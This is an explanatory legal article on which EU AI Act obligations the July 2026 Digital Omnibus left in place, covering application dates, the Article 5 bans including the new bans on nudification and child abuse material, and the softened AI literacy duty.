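# EU AI Act obligations that the July 2026 Digital Omnibus did not delay

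## The AI Act's timetable and what the Omnibus moved

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it binds people and companies in every member state directly, without the need for national laws. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but almost none of its duties applied that day because legislators had spread them over three years. In July 2026, days before the largest batch was due to apply, they changed the schedule through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus). The Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems by a year or more. Most other duties kept their dates, though some of them changed in other ways.

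### Who the Act binds and how it sorts AI

Most duties in the Act fall on providers or deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A software company that builds and sells a tool for ranking job applications is a provider, and a supermarket chain that uses the tool to rank its applicants is a deployer. If the chain builds the tool itself and uses it under its own name, it has both roles. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes at home has neither role, because that use is not professional.

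The Act binds providers anywhere in the world if they place an AI system or model on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. It also binds providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. The Act does not cover purely military, defence and national security uses, or systems that exist only for scientific research.

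The Act is usually described as having four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). Article 5 bans the practices with unacceptable risk, such as harmful manipulation or the unfair scoring of people. High-risk systems come from two lists, and the difference between them matters for the dates. Annex III lists uses, including recruitment, school admissions and watching students for cheating during tests. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product.

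Limited risk is shorthand for the transparency duties in Article 50. For example, a chatbot's users must be told that they are not talking to a human. Minimal-risk systems carry almost no duties, but Article 4 requires providers and deployers of every AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI ("AI literacy"). One system can fall under two levels. A chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also disclose that it is a chatbot.

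The Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models outside this ladder, in Chapter V. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies build them into many different systems. Providers have further duties if their model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

### Four dates for one ban

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, when it became law, but nobody has to obey a particular article until that article's application date. People who ask when the Act comes into force usually need the application date. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confuses the two by using "come into force" for 2 August 2026, the date when the majority of the rules start to apply.

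Under the AI Act, a duty and the means to enforce it can take effect on different dates. Enforcement requires rules that set a penalty and an authority with the power to investigate. The provisions for these are in different chapters from the duties, and the chapters have different application dates.

The bans in Article 5 show the effect best:

- They belong to Chapter II and have applied since 2 February 2025.
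- The penalty rules belong to Chapter XII, which applied from 2 August 2025.
- The powers of the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check AI systems in use or on sale, belong to Chapter IX. That chapter has no early date, so it waited for the general one, 2 August 2026.

For eighteen months, then, a company could break the law while no authority had a power under the Act to open an investigation.

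The European Commission's page for *Recital 179* gives the legislators' reasons why the bans should apply early, which are the unacceptable risk and the effect on other procedures, "such as in civil law". Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* concludes that people affected by a banned system could immediately ask a national court for an injunction, although the Act gave them no express right to damages.

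Lawyers disagreed about when regulators' enforcement powers would begin. Paul, Weiss said August 2025. The Commission apparently agreed, since its February 2025 guidelines gave that date for governance, enforcement and penalties. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* (2025) argued for August 2026, and the firm had the better case on the wording. Article 113 lists the chapters that apply early, and Chapter IX, which contains the enforcement powers, is not among them. (The firm's note misprints it as Chapter VII in places but cites the right articles, 74 and 88 to 93.) Chapter XII does apply early, but requiring member states to write penalty rules by a certain date does not in itself let regulators use them from then. The Commission has since published a timeline that fits this reading, with enforcement of the bans, the literacy duty, the transparency duties and the rules on models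 all starting on 2 August 2026.

Providers of general-purpose AI models have had to comply with their duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to investigate and fine them began a year later. The Commission says this gap was intended.

### Article 113 before and after

Article 113, the last article of the Act, sets one general application date and lists exceptions under lettered points. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces the original wording, while the right-hand column below follows the amended wording.

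| Part of Article 113 | What it covers | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | Unchanged |
| General rule | Everything without a date of its own, including Article 50 (transparency) and Chapter IX (market surveillance) | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Point (a) | Chapters I and II: scope, definitions, literacy, bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, except that two new bans apply from 2 December 2026 |
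| Point (b) | Bodies that certify AI systems, general-purpose models, governance, penalties and confidentiality, but not Article 101 (fines on model providers) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Point (c), Annex III | High-risk uses | 2 August 2026, under the general rule | 2 December 2027 |
| Point (c), Annex I | High-risk products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Point (d), new | Articles 102 to 110, which amend other EU laws | 2 August 2026, under the general rule | 27 July 2026 |

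The original point (c) covered only Article 6(1), the product route. The rules for high-risk uses under Annex III had no date of their own, so they were due on the general date of 2 August 2026. The legislators delayed them by writing a new point (c) that exempts Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III from the general date, rather than by moving that date. Those sections cover what counts as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the obligations of their providers and deployers. The change delayed the rules by 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products. Every provision outside those sections that relied on the general date applied on 2 August 2026, as planned.

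The new point (c) leaves out Section 5 of Chapter III, which covers standards, conformity assessment, certificates and registration. Read literally, this means Section 5 has applied since August 2026, though it can have little effect until the classification rules in Section 1 apply. Article 6(5), which obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on classification, is in Section 1 but is exempt from the delay.

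The legislators did not change the wording of point (b), the important one for model providers. Point (d) makes some articles apply six days earlier. These articles insert references to the AI Act into other EU laws, including those on aviation and vehicle safety and the directive on collective lawsuits by consumers.

Some of the Act's dates are outside Article 113. In Article 57, the Omnibus gave member states until 2 August 2027 to open at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test new systems. Article 111 covers products that were already on the market when a rule began to apply. There the Omnibus added a grace period, until 2 December 2026, for marking the output of older generative systems, and tied the exemption for older high-risk systems to the new, later dates. It kept the existing compliance deadline of 2 August 2027 for providers of models placed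 on the market before 2 August 2025. The date for a particular product therefore depends on both Article 111 and Article 113.

### How the Omnibus came about

The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025 as the AI part of a larger package on digital law (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It had already run a public consultation, a call for evidence, a "reality check" with companies and others affected, and a panel of small firms. The Commission first wanted the start date of the high-risk rules to depend on when support tools such as standards became available. Parliament and Council, the two bodies that adopt EU laws, settled on fixed dates instead, which at least lets companies plan.

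EU legislators explained the delay in recitals 2 and 40 of the Omnibus. Technical standards, which show providers of high-risk systems how to meet the requirements, were not ready on time, and neither were the national authorities or the arrangements for assessing conformity. They argued that complying with the rules in August 2026 without this support would have cost far more than it should and put the rules' effective application at risk.

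The argument about standards applies to little besides the high-risk rules, which explains why the delay went no further. The argument about authorities seems to me to justify a broader delay than the one it was used to support.

The bans and the transparency duties took effect on time, but a member state with no market surveillance authority cannot enforce them. The European Commission acknowledged in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that effective enforcement depends on member states designating and funding their authorities properly.

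The negotiations ran close to the deadline. Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over the products in Annex I delayed it. By 13 May the Council had committed in a letter to accept the agreed text, and Parliament voted for it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, according to a footnote in the Official Journal version of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Official Journal published the Omnibus on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. If it had waited the customary twenty days, as the AI Act did, it would have entered into force on 13 August, eleven days after the high-risk rules for Annex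 III had begun to apply.

### The campaign for a wider pause

Many companies had wanted more than this. In early July 2025 the EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst, published an open letter to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen titled "Stop the Clock". It asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties of general-purpose model providers, which were then a month away. According to Euronews (2025), chief executives from more than 40 European companies backed the letter. Signatories included Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and BNP Paribas, as well as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which develop models and so had a direct interest in delaying the provider duties.

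The signatories complained of unclear and overlapping EU rules. Their most concrete complaint was that the code of practice, a voluntary document meant to help model providers show compliance, had not appeared, although the Act called for it by 2 May 2025. MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025) reports that a separate group of founders and investors made the same complaint that week and cited Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, in support. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), from academics and civil society groups, opposed any delay, for high-risk systems or anything else.

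The Commission at first refused to pause the AI Act. "There is no stop the clock, there is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July 2025, as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. He gave the deadlines in the law as the reason. The Commission could not pause the Act on its own authority, but it could ask Parliament and Council to amend it, and four and a half months later it did so for the high-risk rules only.

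The request for a wider pause was made again during the 2026 negotiations. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, called for pausing the whole framework, including the rules on models and transparency, until at least August 2028. It argued that one common date would give companies legal certainty and leave time for a full review of the Act's effect on competitiveness.

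None of the Omnibus's 47 recitals discusses this request, so the reasons for rejecting it can only be inferred. Timing was probably a major one. Model providers' duties had applied since 2 August 2025, more than three months before the Commission made its proposal, so a pause would have suspended obligations already in force, whereas the high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply. The complaint about the missing code had also become weaker, since according to the European Commission most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models had by then signed the code and were implementing it. Neither reason answers the competitiveness argument, which the legislators did not address.

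### Date, wording and enforcer

For each duty, the Omnibus may have changed the date, the wording or who enforces it, and often it changed only some of these. The AI literacy duty kept its date of 2 February 2025, but legislators rewrote it. Providers and deployers must now support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The eight original bans kept both their date and their wording, but the Omnibus added two more, on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material.

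Summaries of the Omnibus tend to check only whether dates changed. The website article *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* is more careful than most. It warns that "the AI Act was delayed" is misleading, and it counts the new bans correctly. But it also states that "Nothing already in force was rolled back", which is true of the application dates but not of the duty in Article 4, which legislators softened after it had applied for almost eighteen months.

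Changes of enforcer are the easiest to miss because they don't appear in the article that contains the duty. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models, also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. The Omnibus extended that role, with some exceptions, to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group, and to AI systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. If one company in a group offers a chatbot that runs on a sister company's model, and the chatbot manipulates people in a way that Article 5 has banned since February 2025, the AI Office now handles the case instead of a national authority.

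## Prohibited practices under Article 5

Article 5 bans practices rather than technologies, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. For example, emotion-reading software can be legal when a shop uses it on customers but illegal when the shop uses it on staff. Each ban applies only when all of its elements are present, so hard cases usually depend on whether one is missing. Breaches carry the highest fines in the Act.

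Seven of the eight original bans apply to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The eighth, on live biometric identification by police, covers only use. Misuse counts as use, so an employer who uses a supplier's system to infer employees' emotions breaks the law even if the supplier's contract forbids that use. The bans apply to free and open-source systems but not to research and testing before release, so a developer can experiment with manipulative techniques in the lab.

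The main guide to interpreting the bans is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which is about 135 pages long and dated two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. They were not available in all official languages until 29 July 2025, almost six months after companies had to comply, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

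### The eight original bans

| Point | Practice | Elements | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques; a decision the person would not otherwise have made; significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Lawful persuasion |
| (b) | Exploiting vulnerability | Use of a weakness due to age, disability or social or economic situation; distorted behaviour; significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Lawful persuasion |
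| (c) | Social scoring | Scoring of people over time by behaviour or characteristics; worse treatment in an unrelated context, or out of proportion to the behaviour | Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose |
| (d) | Crime prediction | An assessment of the risk that a person will offend, based solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on facts linked to a crime |
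| (e) | Face scraping | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV; a facial recognition database | Targeted searches |
| (f) | Emotion recognition | Inference of emotions; a workplace or education institution | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) | Biometric categorisation | Sorting of individuals by biometric data to infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets |
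| (h) | Live biometric identification | Real-time identification at a distance; a publicly accessible space; law enforcement | Three purposes, with safeguards |

The hardest condition to meet in the first two bans is significant harm. If a shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that only one pair of shoes is left, that is deceptive and may well change the customer's decision, but the price of a pair of shoes is hardly significant harm, and consumer law is the more likely remedy. Using the same trick to draw someone's savings into a fraudulent investment is much more likely to fall under the ban. The provider need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour if the system has that effect. Point (b) doesn't require any special technique, so a lending app that targets people in severe debt and steers them into ruinous loans could fall under it even if everything it tells them is true.

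The ban on biometric categorisation applies only to systems that infer certain listed traits. It covers a camera that infers a passer-by's religion from their face, but not one that infers their age, which is not listed. It also does not cover labelling a lawfully acquired dataset, such as when a developer sorts face images by skin colour to check that the set is balanced.

Point (h) concerns police who scan a public place and match the people in it against a database on the spot. The Act permits this for three purposes:

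- searching for missing persons, or for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Even then, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and obtain authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete everything. Police may use the system only if their member state has passed a law that allows it. Ireland and Denmark have treaty opt-outs that let them decline to apply this ban.

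One of these conditions is the impact assessment described in Article 27, which is among the high-risk rules the Omnibus postponed. Police probably still have to carry it out because Article 5 separately requires it, though the wording could be read differently.

The definitions that Osborne Clarke reproduces determine whether the ban covers several similar uses. Police who search recorded footage the next day are not identifying anyone in real time, but adding a short delay to a live system does not exempt it. An airport gate that compares a traveller with their own passport photo performs one-to-one verification, not identification. A supermarket that scans for known shoplifters on its own behalf is not engaged in law enforcement, so data protection law determines whether the scanning is allowed.

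### Social scoring and credit scoring

A credit score resembles a social score because it turns a person's past conduct into a number and can lead to them losing a home. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing such a score is profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person from their data. The European Commission accepts that this may also be the kind of evaluation covered by point (c).

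Credit scoring based on income, expenses and debts does not meet the last element of the ban, because those data belong to the context of lending and consumer law specifies which of them a lender may consider. The ban does cover a credit agency that decides on a home loan using unrelated personal characteristics.

The Commission likewise says that an insurer may raise a driver's premium because a device in the car has recorded speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk. An insurer that obtains a customer's spending data from a bank and uses it to price life insurance is engaged in social scoring, because the data have no bearing on eligibility. A few irrelevant variables can be enough to make a system prohibited. The Commission's example of a banned tax tool uses income and assets, which are relevant, but also taxpayers' social habits and internet connections.

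Disproportionate treatment can also break the ban, even when the data are relevant. The Commission gives the example of a municipality that scores residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from those with low scores, partly because they returned library books late or put rubbish out on the wrong day. It contrasts this with an online shop that offers faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods. Other customers can still use the standard returns process, so their disadvantage is small and justified.

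The social scoring ban in point (c) can apply even if one organisation produces the score and another acts on it, or if an official makes the final decision, provided the AI's output played a sufficiently important part. Treatment can be "unfavourable" without causing damage, so an extra inspection may count. If an authority investigates, the provider and deployer must show that their data and the resulting treatment are legitimate.

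Governments have used systems like these. Poland abandoned a scheme for profiling unemployed people after it was found unconstitutional, and in 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government risk-scoring system. Both rulings predate the AI Act and were based on other laws.

The weak point in the Commission's approach is the word "related". In one passage, the Commission warns that AI surveillance of a refugee camp, used to judge who might abscond, may be social scoring. In another, it treats data about people's behaviour in a camp as relevant to decisions on resettlement or employment, and says the ban does not cover decisions that use such data if the authority follows migration law. It is far from obvious why obedience in a camp should be relevant to someone's fitness for a job, and a court might well question this.

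### Crime prediction and face scraping

Article 5 bans AI systems that predict the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The European Commission assumes that the ban covers a police system that rates people as likely terrorists using only their age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on facts. For example, police may already suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they joined chat groups on the dark web to buy weapons, and then use software to combine their number-plate records with crime maps.

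The ban covers predictions based solely on profiling, so someone could try to avoid it by adding one trivial fact to a profile. The Commission says any other element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". That seems to fit the ban's purpose, but the authority or court that hears the case still has to make the difficult judgement of whether an element meets that standard.

Maps of likely burglaries fall outside the ban because they assess places. If the police feed a neighbourhood's score into the profile of someone who lives there, the system then assesses a person. Predictions about companies also fall outside the ban, although a sole trader is a natural person and may be protected. The ban doesn't cover predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations.

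Private firms can break this ban, most clearly when they act for the police or have a legal duty to look for particular crimes. A bank, for example, has a duty to screen customers for money laundering, and it stays outside the ban by using the objective data that anti-money-laundering law specifies and having people check the results. In the Commission's view, the ban does not cover a firm that looks for irregularities only to protect its own money, even if it happens to uncover a crime.

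The ban on face scraping covers untargeted collection, such as a crawler that takes every face it finds. Searching social media for one wanted criminal is targeted, as is searching online for victims whom traffickers have advertised. According to the Commission, the ban also covers a company that collects one group of people after another until it has everybody. Skipping websites that have opted out of crawling does not make the scraping lawful under this ban. The ban applies even if the database also has other uses, as long as someone could use it for facial recognition.

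### Emotions at work and in school

This ban exists because the science of emotion recognition is doubtful, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and because unequal power makes it hard for workers and pupils to object. The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include job applicants, trainees, volunteers and people who work from a car or at home. Its examples are useful to compare in pairs, several of which differ by a single fact.

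| Outside the ban | Inside the ban | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting that a driver is tired | Detecting that a call-centre worker is angry | Fatigue is a physical state and anger is an emotion |
| Detecting anger in a caller's voice | Detecting anger in the voice of the worker who answers | The caller is not at work |
| Counting how often a newsreader smiles | Concluding from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Inference of an emotion |
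| Judging the tone of an article from its words | Judging a worker's mood from how they type | Biometric data |
| Tracking eyes in an online exam to catch cheating | Tracking eyes in the same exam to measure anxiety | Inference of an emotion |
| A language app that a learner chooses | The same app when a school requires it | An education institution |

Emotion recognition that Article 5 does not prohibit is still generally high-risk, and its use must be disclosed to the people exposed to it.

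The Commission reads the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses of certified medical devices but not general wellbeing, so a tool used to detect burnout among staff remains illegal even if the employer wants to help them. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so a shop cannot monitor its cashiers' emotions to prevent theft.

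The guidelines are more lenient than the article on two points, and an employer who relies on either is taking a legal risk. First, Article 5 exempts only systems used for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission would also let a call centre analyse its workers' emotions for personal training, if the results never reach the personnel department or affect anyone's prospects. Second, the Commission limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, a condition that is not in point (f). It takes this condition from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", for consistency with the rest of the law. That argument is reasonable, but if the Court of Justice rejected it, software that infers employees' moods from the wording of their emails would become illegal.

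### The bans added on 2 December 2026

The two new bans concern sexual material. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It applies to pictures, video and audio. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material as defined in a 2011 EU directive. It applies regardless of consent and extends to wholly synthetic material.

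In the recitals to the Omnibus, EU legislators justify an explicit ban by citing the spread of "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. They describe the resulting images as sexual violence, mainly against women, and say that AI enables such abuse at scale, but they do not name a particular incident. Newswav's *AI nudification tools set to be banned within EU* cites an Internet Watch Foundation finding that AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse increased more than 260-fold in 2025. In January 2026 the Commission also opened a formal investigation linked to generative AI under other EU digital law, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

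Bertuzzi (2026) reported on 10 March, in *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position*, that member states had added the ban on sexual deepfakes at the last minute, after France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole file. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who helped lead the negotiations, called the ban one of Parliament's key demands.

The earlier bans on manipulation and exploitation apply only to systems that distort someone's behaviour. A nudification app does not change any decision its victim makes, and she may not know that the image exists. In February 2025 the European Commission listed child abuse material and sexually explicit deepfakes among the harms that these bans should help prevent, but without a new ban, a regulator would have had to interpret them very broadly to cover nudification apps.

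Point (ba) does not cover a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini if no intimate parts are visible, whether or not the colleague agreed. It also excludes cartoons and physically impossible bodies. Only the person's face, voice or body has to be realistic, so a believable nude on the surface of Mars would still be covered. The ban applies to edits of an existing intimate image that expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown, but not to edits that only change something like the background or brightness. Images outside the ban may still break privacy or criminal law, and a lawful deepfake may need a label under Article 50.

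Point (bb) has one exception, for cases where national law recognises a defence to the ordinary criminal offence. The legislators had in mind police investigations and safety tests of whether a model will produce such material. Because the defence comes from national law, a tester's protection may vary by country.

### The tests for providers and deployers

A new paragraph 1a sets different tests for providers and deployers. A provider breaks either ban in one of two ways:

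- The system's intended purpose is to produce the prohibited material.
- The material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, nobody needs to modify it significantly to get that result, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

An app sold for undressing people in photos is prohibited on the first ground. A general image generator has a different purpose, so only the second ground can apply. It is prohibited if it has no filter and produces a nude of a real person whenever a user asks in plain words. If it has good filters and produces such an image once, by a fluke, the result is not reproducible. Most real cases will fall between these two.

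Consent can make a product lawful that would otherwise be prohibited. An app that makes intimate images of its own adult users may be sold, but the legislators expect its provider to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, and a box that the user ticks on someone else's behalf is unlikely to be enough.

Whether a deployer breaches the ban depends on their purpose in using the system. A photographer who retouches landscapes with a poorly safeguarded image generator does not breach it, even if the generator unexpectedly produces a prohibited image, although the provider may have broken the law. Someone who bypasses the safeguards of a well-protected system to generate a fake nude image of a colleague does breach it, even if the provider complied fully.

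It is less clear how the ban applies to private individuals. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. But purely personal use does not make someone a deployer, which seems to exclude a teenager who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photo. The Commission's 2025 guidelines could bring the teenager within the ban, because they do not treat criminal activity as purely personal. This argument works only if the act is a crime under national law, and it relies on a non-binding passage written before the ban existed. Criminal law is probably a more direct way to address such cases.

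### How good must the safeguards be?

One objection to the second ground is that "reasonable and adequate" is too vague for a provider to know when it has done enough. No filter on a general image generator is perfect, and a company that blocks 99% of attempts cannot tell from the article whether it has complied. Because guessing wrong has serious consequences, a small developer might remove lawful features, such as generating artistic nudes.

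Recital 12 lists measures a provider could take, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider that keeps control of its system by running it through its own website may also be expected to follow up cases of misuse. For open-source systems, what counts as a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released them, presumably because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

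This answers part of the objection. Providers now know what kinds of measures to consider and that they need evidence of how well those measures work, so an untested filter is not enough. But "sufficiently" is still vague, and the state of the art changes. Paragraph 1a also requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than reducing its likelihood. If the two conflict, the article prevails, because recitals explain EU law but cannot override it.

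Recital 12 also leaves the line between misuse and modification unclear. Providers must anticipate users who get round a filter without significant technical modification, which plainly includes those who use a cleverly worded prompt. Someone who retrains an open model on pornography has probably modified it significantly. Attaching a small add-on file to an image model, which anyone can do in minutes after downloading one, falls between these cases. Many open-source providers' obligations could depend on whether that counts as "significant" modification.

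There is still a case for the loose wording. The legislators defend the bans in recital 14 as a proportionate limit on free expression and business, partly because providers of general systems need only take reasonable and adequate measures. Clearer rules are possible, but punishing every failure might drive general image generators off the market, and a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date.

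### Cases so far

No formal decision, investigation or court reference under Article 5 had become known by early December 2026. Authorities had held their powers under the Act for only four months, and many countries had been slow to appoint any. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Commission's own examples are therefore still the main guide to what the original bans cover.

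On 2 December, the day the new bans took effect, the Commission sent information requests to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. Stanciuc reports that the companies must explain how nudification apps reach people through their services and what they have done to limit this. The choice of law makes sense because Article 5 is aimed mainly at those who make or use a banned system, while these companies help people find one. Pressing four large platforms may also be quicker than tracing the makers of many small apps. On 3 December, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU.

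## The duty to support AI literacy

Few companies will do anything close to what Article 5 bans, but Article 4 applies to almost every organisation that uses AI at work, including a bakery that plans its orders with forecasting software. Article 4 concerns "AI literacy", which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause.

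The duty covers an organisation's staff and anyone else who operates or uses an AI system on its behalf, such as a temp or an outside recruiter. The organisation does not have to teach its customers or the people its systems affect, but it must consider them when it decides what its staff need to know. Open-source systems are outside the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or 50. A firm whose only AI is an open-source spam filter probably has no literacy duty, but a firm that runs an open-source chatbot has one.

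### The old and new wording

The Omnibus replaced the whole article. Osborne Clarke's mark-up shows both versions:

| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisation must do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy | Take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy |
| Level that staff must reach | "Sufficient", which the Act did not define | None: the organisation need not guarantee any specific level for any individual |
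| What it must take into account | Staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom it uses the system | Unchanged |
| What public bodies must do | Nothing under this article | The Commission and member states must support organisations' efforts, with practical examples and recommendations |

Under the old text, an employer that did its best was not in breach just because one employee learned nothing, so the new sentence about guarantees mostly confirms what the duty already meant. The removal of the word "sufficient" matters more, because it had required an employer to have some idea of what level of AI literacy each job needed and whether the people doing it had reached that level.

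A company could probably meet the new duty by emailing its staff a link to a free course and giving them an hour to take it, without ever checking whether anyone did, as long as the course suits the staff and the systems they use. This would have been hard to defend under the old duty, because the company would have had no way of knowing whether anyone's literacy was sufficient.

Suppose a company tests its staff after training, finds that half of them think the chatbot checks its answers against a verified database, and does nothing more. This would have breached the old text, because the company knew about the problem and could have done more. It has a decent defence under the new text, although an authority could reply that by ignoring its own test results, the company is not taking its staff's knowledge into account.

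An organisation that does nothing breaches both the original and the amended duty. Showing the same generic video to a receptionist and to a recruiter who uses software to rank applicants probably breaches both too, because the amendment kept the list of factors to consider.

In one case, the new duty could even require more than the old one. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, written about the old text, assumes that experienced AI developers and data scientists already have basic AI literacy, though they may need regular updates. Their employer could have argued that it had already met the old duty. The new duty sets no level of literacy that would satisfy it, so, read literally, it still requires the same employer to do something, such as brief its developers on new risks. An authority seems unlikely to spend time on this.

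No market surveillance authority could enforce the old wording while it applied, because the authorities' powers began six days after the new wording took effect. It is more natural to read the old wording as applying until the Omnibus became law, but a company might argue that the softer wording also governs its earlier conduct, because Article 113 still gives 2 February 2025 as the date from which the whole chapter applies.

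### How the wording changed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have removed the duty from companies. Under its version of Article 4, the Commission and the member states would instead "encourage" providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. The Board brings together the national data protection authorities, and the Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. According to the National Law Review, the two bodies recommended keeping an obligation on companies to ensure that their staff are AI-literate.

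On 18 February, member states were due to examine a revised compromise text from the Council's Presidency. The version that Parliament and Council agreed reverses the Commission's proposal by keeping a duty on companies, as the data protection bodies wanted, but companies no longer have to meet the standard. The Commission and member states also have a supporting role, which is what remains of the proposal.

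The official reasons changed along with the text. The Commission had argued that a single rule did not suit all types of organisation and was therefore ineffective. In recital 8 of the final text, the legislators no longer call the duty ineffective and object only to "stringent obligations", which leaves room for a mild one. They kept the argument that the old duty burdened smaller firms in particular, and the remark that literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal obligations and sanctions.

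### Was the burden real?

The figures behind the burden argument come from a staff working document that the European Commission published with its proposal. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. Of those who answered the literacy question, 54%, which works out at 20 of 37 companies, said that uncertainty about Article 4 had added to their costs, even though they were already training staff before the law required it. Thirteen put the added cost at up to €10,000 a year and six at up to €50,000.

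These sums could hurt a small firm. For a company of 40 people, €10,000 is €250 per employee per year, and legal advice on the meaning of "sufficient" costs about the same for a firm with ten employees as for one with a thousand. Companies and public authorities also told the Commission that market surveillance authorities would have wide discretion to decide what was sufficient, and that this deterred them from using AI. The Commission's impact assessment did not consider these effects because legislators added the literacy duty later, during negotiations on the original Act.

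But the survey gives little support for weakening the duty. Almost half of the 44 respondents had more than 750 employees, so it is not mainly evidence about small firms. Companies that volunteer to follow a law early are also the least likely to need a legal requirement to train their staff, so for them the duty may well have added only paperwork to training they already provided. The employers that Article 4 might have changed are those that had not trained their staff, and they are unlikely to have signed the AI Pact. The working document also concludes that the duty "does not achieve its objective", but its survey figures measure cost and uncertainty rather than what anyone learned.

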